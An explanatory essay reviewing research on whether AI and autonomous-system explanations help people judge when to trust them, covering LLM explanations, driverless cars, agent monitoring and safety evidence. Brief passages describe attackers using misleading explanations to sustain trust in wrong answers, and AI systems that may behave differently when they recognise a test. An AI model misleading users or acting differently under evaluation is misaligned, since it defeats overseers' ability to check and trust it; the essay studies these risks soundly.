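If a fluent explanation can make people agree with a machine, a more persuasive one might make them agree even more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Participants read a few facts about someone and guessed whether that person earned more than a certain amount or, for students, had passed a course. All saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. After every guess, participants learned whether they had been right.

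None of the explanations measurably changed how often people were right, but people followed the machine more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone, and also slowed people down.

Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found with older kinds of explanation.

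An attacker who can change a system's explanations, but not its answers, might also use them to keep people trusting the system when it is wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured how well this works. More than 200 people saw right answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with misleading ones, rated their trust from 1 to 7, and said what they had based their ratings on. These ratings are more informative than those in most trust surveys because the researchers could compare ratings of right and wrong answers.

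Most participants based their trust on the explanation. When they did, they gave wrong answers an average rating of 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that was not significant. Participants who drew on what they already knew were much better at telling wrong answers from right ones, rating them 4.47 and 5.76. But participants drew on their own knowledge in only about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

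Trust also depended on how hard the question was. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more than right ones on hard questions. This is unfortunate because people mostly want a machine's help with questions they find hard.

People who had caught more misleading explanations in a row trusted the next answer less. Their average trust rating was 4.1 after catching one and about 2 after catching ten. Fan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of repeated exposure, but part of the difference may arise because only unusually sceptical or knowledgeable people would catch ten in a row, and they would probably have given low ratings anyway.

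### Experienced players in a quiz tournament

Most of these experiments had people work on unfamiliar problems for about twenty minutes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in nine teams, with AI agents as teammates. In one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer to a question. It then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided on a final answer.

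The teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% in the end. Choosing one of the two agents at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and always choosing the better one 77.6%, so people and machines together did better than either could alone. Teams that started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, so overreliance was rare.

Explanations seem to account for few of the teams' revised answers. One of the researchers, who knew such tournaments well, watched recordings to find out why teams changed their answers. In 54.8% of cases, teams followed the two agents because the agents agreed with each other, and in 35.0% they relied on their own knowledge. Explanations were the reason in 4.4% of cases and confidence scores in 2.2%.

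Agreement could also mislead teams. When a team had a wrong answer and one agent shared it, the team rejected the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. When the agents and the players disagreed, trusting whoever had the highest confidence score would have worked about as well as tossing a coin.

Gor and colleagues compared the features of explanations that accompanied right answers with those of explanations that players chose. Explanations of right answers tended to show an understanding of the question and contain coherent reasoning. Players favoured explanations with quotations and familiar wording. Only the use of evidence from the question itself ranked high on both lists. In one match, two agents disagreed and the less confident one cited the text of the question. A player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more," and the team switched to that agent's answer, which was right.

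Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. This doesn't prove that the citations caused the increase, since better agents may cite more. But a player can check a quotation from the question in a second, unlike a general claim about the topic.

### When checking is easier than solving

Explanations sometimes improve people's decisions but usually don't. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider the explanation's faithfulness to the machine's reasoning largely irrelevant to that person's decision, though it may matter to an engineer looking for faults.

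An explanation can help people spot a wrong answer if it makes the answer easier to check. If a machine claims that a maze has a way out, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the machine also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. A program might predict that a defendant will reoffend and explain that age and earlier convictions counted most. The judge then knows which factors the program used, but not whether the prediction is true.

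Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five, and in all five it clearly helped the person and the machine do better together than either did alone. It did not clearly do so in any of the other 24. The split is suspiciously clean, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations themselves, so the list illustrates their theory but is a weak test of it.

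Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which covers five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's supposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

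The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not on the small or medium ones. People could solve a small maze almost as easily as they could check the route. A list of directions ("left, up, right, up") was so laborious to follow that it worked no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

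People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain by it. If the machine is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right answer, checking earns an average of 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus. With the smaller bonus it earns a fifth of a cent, which is too little for most people to trace a route through 2,500 squares.

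The theory explains much of the other evidence. On the law questions, a student could compare each step of the argument with a text in front of her. On the visual puzzles, people had to work through the shapes again to check a sentence about them. No explanation of a stranger's income lets anyone verify it. The theory also fits a study cited in *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing chatbot answers back to scholarly papers. In that study, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced overreliance.

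An explanation can be useless to people who are already good at the task. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's working. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, too small to show that the working did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. When language models had to judge the answers without reasoning first, seeing the working raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

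Palod and colleagues found something similar. People who said they could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with a trace. People who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation and did slightly or much worse with every kind of explanation, though there were few such cases.

Some results don't clearly fit the theory that explanations help when they are easy to check. The experts' explanations of the law questions should have been about as easy to check as the language model's, yet they helped much less. The two-sided explanation may have helped people by giving them a reason to doubt, without letting them verify anything. The theory also risks becoming circular. If researchers decide that an explanation was easy to check because it helped, no result could count against the theory. The best direct evidence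 so far comes from maze tasks, in which Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled the effort of solving and the effort of checking separately.

An explanation helps people spot wrong answers only if it looks different when the answer is wrong, so being easy to read is not enough. In the mazes, a wrong answer always came with a visible mistake, but a language model can defend a wrong answer in clear, pleasant prose that contains no obvious error. People may then mistake reading the explanation for checking it.

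Better models do not automatically give more useful explanations. Zhu and colleagues compared seven language models, using other language models as judges, and found that the most accurate tended to give justifications that were among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because of a problem with wrong answers. They also followed one small model through its training on school arithmetic problems. When judges had accepted a wrong answer shown on its own, seeing the model's working led them to recognise the error 71.7% of the time before the model was trained on people's preferences and 60.2% afterwards. The preference training probably made all the model's explanations more fluent, including the bad ones.

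New information helped people spot wrong answers, but rewording the explanations or adding phrases that expressed the model's confidence did not. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had the model compare its solution with several alternatives and point out where they conflicted. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

An explanation is most likely to help people spot a wrong answer when they cannot easily judge the answer itself but can easily check the evidence the explanation cites. Suppose a care robot tells a woman that her mother has skipped lunch, and explains that the plate is still full in the fridge. A neighbour can open the fridge and check. If the robot instead advises the woman to call a doctor because of tiny changes in how her mother walks, she cannot easily check the explanation, and it would help her more to know how often such warnings turn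 out to be right.

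## Explanations for people who ride with, work beside or delegate to machines

The students and quiz players could reject a machine's answer before it had any effect, but a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi has no steering wheel with which to stop a lane change. A worker carrying a wardrobe downstairs with a robot cannot let go to question how it is holding its end. An explanation may help these people prepare for the machine's next move or decide whether to depend on it again, but it rarely lets them overrule the current one.

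People pay less attention to a machine that works by itself. A chatbot user is at least looking at the answer, but a passenger in a self-driving car may be asleep, and an office worker may be at lunch while an agent reorganises her files. By the time either of them hears a reason, the car has turned or the files have moved, so the timing of an explanation matters as well as its content.

### Before the manoeuvre or after it

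Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, gave 32 people four automated drives of six to eight minutes each in a simulator, a real Nissan facing a set of screens. On every drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or stopping for an emergency vehicle. On one drive it gave no reasons. On another, a voice gave the reason seven seconds in advance ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). On a third, the voice gave the reason within a second after the car acted ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."). On the fourth, the car asked for permission ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?").

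Only the advance explanations raised trust ratings. People trusted the car more on the drive with these explanations than on the silent drive (p = 0.013), the drive with explanations afterwards (p = 0.018) and the drive with requests for permission (p = 0.04). Average trust across the two drives with plain explanations did not differ significantly from trust on the silent drive (p = 0.48). Anxiety and mental effort did not differ significantly between the drives.

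Participants thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent than the one that announced its plans. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, these two were close together at the top, so the apparent value of a veto depends partly on how the experimenter asks about it.

An advance message both warns people and gives them a reason. Du and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the voice never said only "Slowing down". Koo and colleagues (2015), whose work Du and colleagues review, did separate them. Drivers felt best about a car that gave only its reasons, but they drove most safely when it also said what it was doing. They drove least safely when they heard only what it was doing. A manufacturer that tested only how drivers felt would have chosen the reasons-only message over the safer one that gave both.

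The 2019 result also calls for caution because, according to the study's list of events, each type of explanation was tested with a different set of events. In the drive with explanations afterwards, a truck stopped abruptly. Nothing so alarming happened in the drive with advance explanations, so the truck may account for some of the difference in trust.

At 50 km/h a car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so it can announce a detour that early but not a child who runs out from behind a van. In an emergency, the explanation will usually have to come afterwards. A 2018 study by Körber and colleagues, also in the review, found that explaining afterwards why a car had handed back control made people feel they understood it better, but did not significantly raise their trust. That could be the right outcome, since a person who understands why the car handed back control may have no reason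 to trust it more.

### When the machine should speak up

Timing also matters over weeks and months of use. Papagni and colleagues argue that trust is most at stake at the first encounter and after the machine does something unexpected. In between, a user whose expectations are met grows confident and is less likely to ask how the machine decides.

When people first encounter a machine, they have no record of its behaviour to judge it by, so they rely partly on its supplier's reputation. Papagni and colleagues give the example of Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that books appointments and imitates human hesitations such as "um". People could mistake it for a human caller. Critics questioned Google's intentions as well as the product, and explaining how Duplex chose an appointment time would not have answered them.

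After the first encounter, a designer might reserve explanations for surprises. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driverless taxi that works roughly this way. A language model compares the passenger's latest request with the car's current action and a short summary of the surroundings. It triggers an explanation only if the car is overriding or delaying the request for a clear safety reason. For example, a passenger who has asked the taxi to hurry gets an explanation if it slows down for safety.

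This would spare passengers constant explanations, but whether they get one depends more on their wishes than on danger. If a passenger asks for more speed in fog and the taxi speeds up, there is no conflict to explain. The explanation also comes too late to give much warning. The language model uses only the car's current behaviour, and the summary leaves out anything more than 50 metres away, a distance the car covers in less than four seconds at 50 km/h.

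Giving no explanations during uneventful periods is also risky. The crew of the Royal Majesty had no reason to ask about a navigation system that seemed to be working. If explanations were given only when users were surprised, the crew would have received none while their ship drifted off course.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

Explanations can also damage trust in a car that drives well. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short simulated videos of a self-driving car in situations such as a merge, a flat tyre or a pedestrian in the road. Each person saw nine situations in three versions. The car always drove correctly, and only the explanation differed between versions. In one situation, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason for braking. The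 third also got the action wrong, saying that the car was merging right.

| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

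Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points, on average, when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash if carried out. This result, shown in the last row, surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving had not changed.

The participants' reaction is reasonable if the explanation comes from the system that drives the car. A system that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may wrongly predict how the pedestrian will move, even if braking was right this time. But if a separate component writes the explanations, a mistake in one may reveal nothing about the driving. Passengers cannot tell which kind of car they are in. The researchers suggest separate indicators for the quality of the driving and of the explanations, but admit that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

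Every video had an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether a correct explanation is better than none. It does show that manufacturers take a risk when they add explanations that are worse than the driving.

The errors were also easy to catch, since anyone can see that a pedestrian is not on a bicycle. If a car brakes because of a faulty sensor but its explanation is a patch of ice that nobody inside can see, passengers have no reason to lose confidence, although this car is more dangerous. If manufacturers respond by making explanations vaguer, the problem gets worse. "Braking, obstacle ahead" is less likely to be visibly wrong than "Braking, a cyclist is crossing" because it gives passengers less to check.

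Two thirds of the videos contained an error, yet people's general trust in self-driving cars did not change significantly over the session. They did report understanding less about why such cars make their decisions. Perhaps they sensibly blamed the particular car rather than self-driving cars in general, or perhaps one session was too short to change a general attitude.

### Predicting what a real car will do

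The strongest recent study of explanations in cars measures people's mental models of the car rather than their trust in it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in September 2026, introduced CW-Net, a system from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional. CW-Net translates the reasoning of the neural network that plans a car's movements into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", without changing how the car drives.

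If a car keeps stopping on a clear road next to a row of parked vehicles, the person at the wheel might think it is waiting for a pedestrian. But if the display reads "approaching stopped vehicle", she can work out that the car has mistaken a parked vehicle for traffic and will probably do the same on the next street.

The researchers tested CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel, and in a larger simulation study with non-experts. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately, and that the simulation study gave similar results. These findings do not show that passengers trusted the car more, or more appropriately. Zewe mentions appropriate trust only as something the technique could build in the longer term.

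Users' predictions of what a system will do are arguably a better measure than their trust ratings, because predictions can be checked against what the system does. An explanation that reveals a fault should lower trust, but a study that treats higher ratings as success would count that as a failure. Correct predictions are less useful to passengers than to safety drivers, who can brake. A passenger who expects her taxi to stop for no reason can only brace herself, and perhaps choose other transport next time.

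Motional expects the operators and developers of other machines, from drones to surgical robots, to need similar insight. In an operating theatre, the surgeon rather than the patient would benefit from a live display, because a patient under anaesthetic is even less able to use one than a passenger is.

### Working beside a robot

A person who works beside a robot will often have to decide whether to follow it again after it makes a mistake. In a 2017 study that Papagni and colleagues describe, Robinette and colleagues let people choose whether to follow a robot's guidance out of a risky situation. When the robot failed, people reported significantly less trust in it than when it succeeded, and they were less inclined to follow it later. Since no autonomous system is perfect, Papagni and colleagues think designers need ways to restore trust after a failure, and they see explanation as one.

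Whether trust *should* return depends on the cause of the mistake. Suppose a warehouse robot drops a box and reports that its grippers slip on wet cardboard. The woman working beside it now knows to carry the wet boxes herself, and she can go on trusting the robot with dry ones. If it apologises for an unusual error instead, her trust may recover just as well, but the robot may drop the next wet box on her foot. The two messages could score equally in a study that measured only her trust. The same doubt applies to the bottle-opening robot. Its display of planned steps raised people's trust, but they never had to hand it a bottle.

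A robot's accuracy also limits how much an explanation can help. If a robot gives the right advice 99 times in 100, a co-worker who always follows it makes one mistake, and a perfect explanation could prevent only that one. If the robot is right 80 times in 100, a perfect explanation could prevent 20 mistakes. If the robot never errs, an explanation can help only by persuading people to follow its advice, and a merely persuasive explanation would do that as well as an informative one.

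The same problem weakens the driving experiments. The simulated cars in the studies by Du and colleagues and Kaufman and colleagues never drove badly, so neither study could test whether explanations help people recognise a car that does.

### What people do while an agent works

A software agent's user has more opportunity to intervene than a passenger does, because she can usually stop the agent. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company about what they do while an agent is running. Eleven of them used agents several times a day.

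Ten of the 12 people said they often watch the agent to catch errors and wrong assumptions. One had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But people caught such problems only occasionally, and they mostly found the reasoning traces illegible. One person who tried to follow runs closely still missed the moment a run finished "all the time".

Participants also felt that watching the agent wasted their time, partly because they could not predict how long a run would last. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." In Lee and See's terms, this is closer to reliance than to trust, since that person had no way to judge whether the agent deserved trust.

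These people knew agents well and worked in technology. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday will probably get even less from its trace.

### Decisions that nobody asked the agent to make

Even a user who reads and understands everything an agent did can miss a wrong assumption. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps, sees that the price matches the website, and tells it to buy the tickets. At the entrance there is a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

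Nothing in the agent's account was false, but the teacher had never thought about residency and so had no reason to ask about it. A contrastive explanation would have required the teacher to name the alternative first. Both research teams propose showing users the choices an agent made without instructions.

Pu and colleagues built a panel called Sidecar that sits next to the agent's window. A second AI model reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the user never specified, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to calculate how many dishes the guests need. It also suggests new ideas, and the user can chat with it without disturbing the agent. Sixteen people each did one task with the panel and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web tools.

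| While the agent worked | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, and one interrupted it as a result. That is an advantage over a report that arrives at the end. But the study did not measure whether people accepted fewer bad decisions or ended up with better work, and it tested the list of decisions only together with the chat and the suggestions. Mental demand also doubled, which is a serious drawback for people who delegated the task to save effort.

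Many participants said they looked at Sidecar's panel more than at the code the agent was writing, so they could easily miss a decision that the second model did not list. The model also has to predict which decisions a person cares about. One designer wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font, but the panel showed her choices about an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent.

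Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured deference directly. They gave 48 people who knew some statistics two questions to answer from data. One was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Experts can analyse these data in several defensible ways and get results that point in opposite directions. Participants gave an estimate, saw the AI's work, then gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or the lowest result. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each.

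The researchers calculated how much weight people gave to the extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate)

If someone starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 16, the weight is 6/10, or 0.6. Someone who ignores the result scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

When people saw several analyses, this weight was 0.28 lower, a standardised effect of −0.63, which is very large by the study's scale. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the defensible results. They spent about 138 seconds longer on the review and rated the material 0.67 points harder on a nine-point scale, but two thirds still preferred the display with several analyses. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three.

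The size of the effect depends partly on the design. An agent in ordinary use will not always pick the most extreme defensible result, and when it picks a more moderate one, there is less deference to correct. The analysis also excluded outliers, which was not in the preregistered plan. But the experiment gives good reason to think that people will not come up with the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis.

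An extra 138 seconds is a short delay before buying 56 tickets, but for someone who delegates 30 small tasks a day, it would add up to 69 minutes. An agent would have to limit such displays to decisions that could turn out badly, and it cannot always identify them. The agent in the example had no information about where the children lived.

### From the laboratory to daily use

Participants in the simulator could not be hurt, and those who watched a ten-second video did not have to ride in the car. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires a person to have something at risk, so by their standard most of these participants were not trusting anything. Their trust ratings are forecasts of how they would feel, and are the least dependable results in this research. Real danger could make people listen more carefully to an explanation, or leave them too frightened to take it in.

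The experiments also presented surprises far more often than ordinary use does. Du and colleagues gave each person 12 unexpected events in about half an hour, while a commuter might wait weeks for one. Most explanations she heard would concern traffic lights and junctions, and she might have stopped listening before an important one came. If Papagni and colleagues are right about how confidence grows, the benefit of advance explanations probably shrinks with use. Novelty may also have inflated the results for Sidecar, since five of its 16 users mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

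Some findings should apply better to daily life. The agent users worked with commercial agents and waited through real delays, and the software logged where they spent their time, so the drop in tab-switching does not depend on anyone's opinion of the machine. They had little stake in the videos and web tools they made, though. The failure to think of alternatives is probably worse in daily life, where no experimenter asks people what they would try next. CW-Net was tested in a real car, but on a closed track and with drivers whose job was to pay attention.

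Wrong explanations would probably lower passengers' confidence in real cars too, but not by the same amount. A car whose explanations were wrong two times out of three would not stay on the market. If errors were rare, the effect might depend on whether a passenger noticed one and how frightening it was.

A more convincing study would follow people for months as they use a machine that sometimes fails. This is feasible for agents, because companies already record when users stop a run or reverse a change. A company could give explanations to half of its users and compare how often each group stopped runs that were going wrong and runs that were going well. Passengers in driverless taxis have no equivalent action, so researchers would have to record whether they choose to ride. If explanations improve their judgement, passengers should become more willing to ride in conditions the car handles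 well and less willing in conditions it handles badly, such as snowy evenings.

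## What tests, proofs and legal recourse can do instead

Passengers who cannot judge a driverless taxi by its explanations can still look at how often the company's taxis crash. The company may also offer a mathematical proof about its software, a certificate from an outside body, or a promise to pay if something goes wrong. None of these shows why a taxi changed lanes, so their value depends on how much passengers can safely infer from each one.

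### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has covered n miles without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

A sceptic can assume that the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers and ask how many miles would bring this chance down to 5%. The answer is

n = −ln 0.05 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They use the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

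With this formula, rare failures are much harder to rule out than common ones. If the care robot's contract allows one failure in a thousand evenings, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 evenings without a failure, which a thousand robots could complete in three days. To show that the robot fails to unlock the door in fewer than 1% of fires, the manufacturer would need about 300 fires in which the door was unlocked every time. If one home in 300 has a fire each year, a thousand robots would take about 90 years to encounter 300 fires.

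A fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and a fleet with three needs about 711 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, because several earlier estimates used a bell curve, which is inaccurate for such small numbers.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars were ten times safer, it would take ten times as many miles.

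Researchers have concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that driverless cars are safe before the public rides in them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) likewise warns that it could be impossible to measure their safety accurately until large numbers of them are on the roads. The first passengers therefore have to take the risk before their rides have produced the evidence needed to judge it.

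### Waymo's first 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its cars' mileage and crashes. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars, this record would have supported an upper limit of about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

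But people have died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles. Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes up to August 2026 and notes that nobody has proved the vehicles caused them. According to NBC Bay Area, Waymo blamed a human driver for a collision in San Francisco in January 2025. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes another in August 2026, after the period the published record covers.

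The human rate of 1.09 includes victims of other people's mistakes, so leaving out crashes that other drivers caused would be wrong. Counting every crash against that rate would also be unfair, because a death in a two-car crash appears once in the national rate but on the records of both cars. The national rate also includes motorcycles, lorries and country roads. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

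The evidence on injuries is much stronger. By the company's figures, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and its own cars had about 3. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for the company's cars. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They make it plausible that the cars also kill fewer people, although a rare fault could kill someone without first causing many lesser injuries.

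An American research body funded by insurers has checked part of this record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed incident reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even scrapes that human drivers would ignore, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

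This check is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. The law does not require any operator to publish its mileage, and other operators publish very little or none. A passenger in one of their cars may be able to find out how many times it has crashed, but not whether that number is high for the distance driven.

### Updates, new roads and tests

The formula assumes that the cars stay the same while the miles accumulate, but Waymo's total combines several versions of its software and hardware because there would be too little data to assess each one separately. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the cars drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a version in use for two months would cover about 34 million miles. Even with no deaths, this would show only that its rate was below 8.8 per 100 million miles, eight times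 the human rate.

A software update can introduce a fault that no earlier record could reveal. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the road-safety regulator, describes how Waymo's cars broke this rule. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new version changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus.

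There was no sign of the school bus violations in tens of millions of earlier miles, because Waymo's earlier software did not behave this way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review came after that update. The regulator has opened a new inquiry to find out why.

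One could treat each update as a trial and estimate how often updates introduce a fault. Twenty harmless updates in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of a company's updates do so. A passenger in a newly updated car is therefore relying mostly on how well the company tests its updates, and mileage is weak evidence of that.

New surroundings weaken the inference in the same way. The published comparison leaves out motorways, and the five cities it covers have little snow. In July 2026, Waymo said it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, where winters are snowy, and it also plans to operate in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. The record from Phoenix is still evidence about these places, since a car that recognises pedestrians in one city will probably recognise them in another. But nobody can use that record to work out the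 crash rate in a Denver snowstorm.

Autonomous cars can meet unfamiliar conditions even in familiar cities. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. The company had no complete remedy at first, so it restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement. This was a sensible response to the gap in the evidence because it kept the cars closer to the conditions in which they had performed well.

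A record is much weaker evidence if the system behaves differently under test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. More tests of the same kind would have kept producing good results. An AI system could also behave differently under test without anyone planning it. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a model can internally represent a situation as a possible test without mentioning this in its output.

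If a care robot opened the door whenever it recognised that a fire was staged, even a thousand staged fires would not show whether it would open the door in a real one. Testers can try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or look inside the system for signs that it can tell the two apart. Records from ordinary use, such as Waymo's, are less affected by this problem, but they exist only for systems that people already depend on.

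### Proofs that nobody has to follow

A proof can cover every case of a certain kind, including those that nobody has tested. For example, nobody can test every pair of even numbers to check that their sum is even. But any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. Formal verification applies the same kind of reasoning to software.

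A computer-checked proof states the claim and every step of the argument in a formal language. A checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects any step that doesn't. The checker can be small enough for experts to inspect thoroughly, even if the program that found the proof is huge and opaque. A user therefore has to trust the checker and the wording of the claim, but doesn't have to trust the program that found the proof or follow its reasoning.

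In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing open problem in quantum computing theory. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a body of data. It shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

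The proof checker Lean has certified an AI system's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Researchers can therefore build on the theorem without knowing how the system searched or why it tried one idea before another. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it. Their understanding will be useful for further work, but the theorem's truth doesn't depend on it.

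This is the strongest example of trust without explanation, and it resembles the maze in which people could check a highlighted route without solving the maze. But the theorem's users depend only on a precise statement, while the daughter depends on a robot in a house, and no one has precisely stated everything she wants from it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Such work used to be very slow, and verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

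The results are valuable, but each has limits. For one RISC-V library, the proof shows only that certain single-threaded test programs built from it, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library computes the right answers, since a program can give a wrong answer without misusing its memory.

### Why "drive safely" is hard to specify

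To prove that a car drives safely, an engineer first has to define safe driving. Britain's Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left "as soon as you can" without cutting in. People learn what this means from an instructor and a lot of practice, but a proof would need exact distances, which depend on speed, rain, the vehicle behind and whether a lorry is about to pull out.

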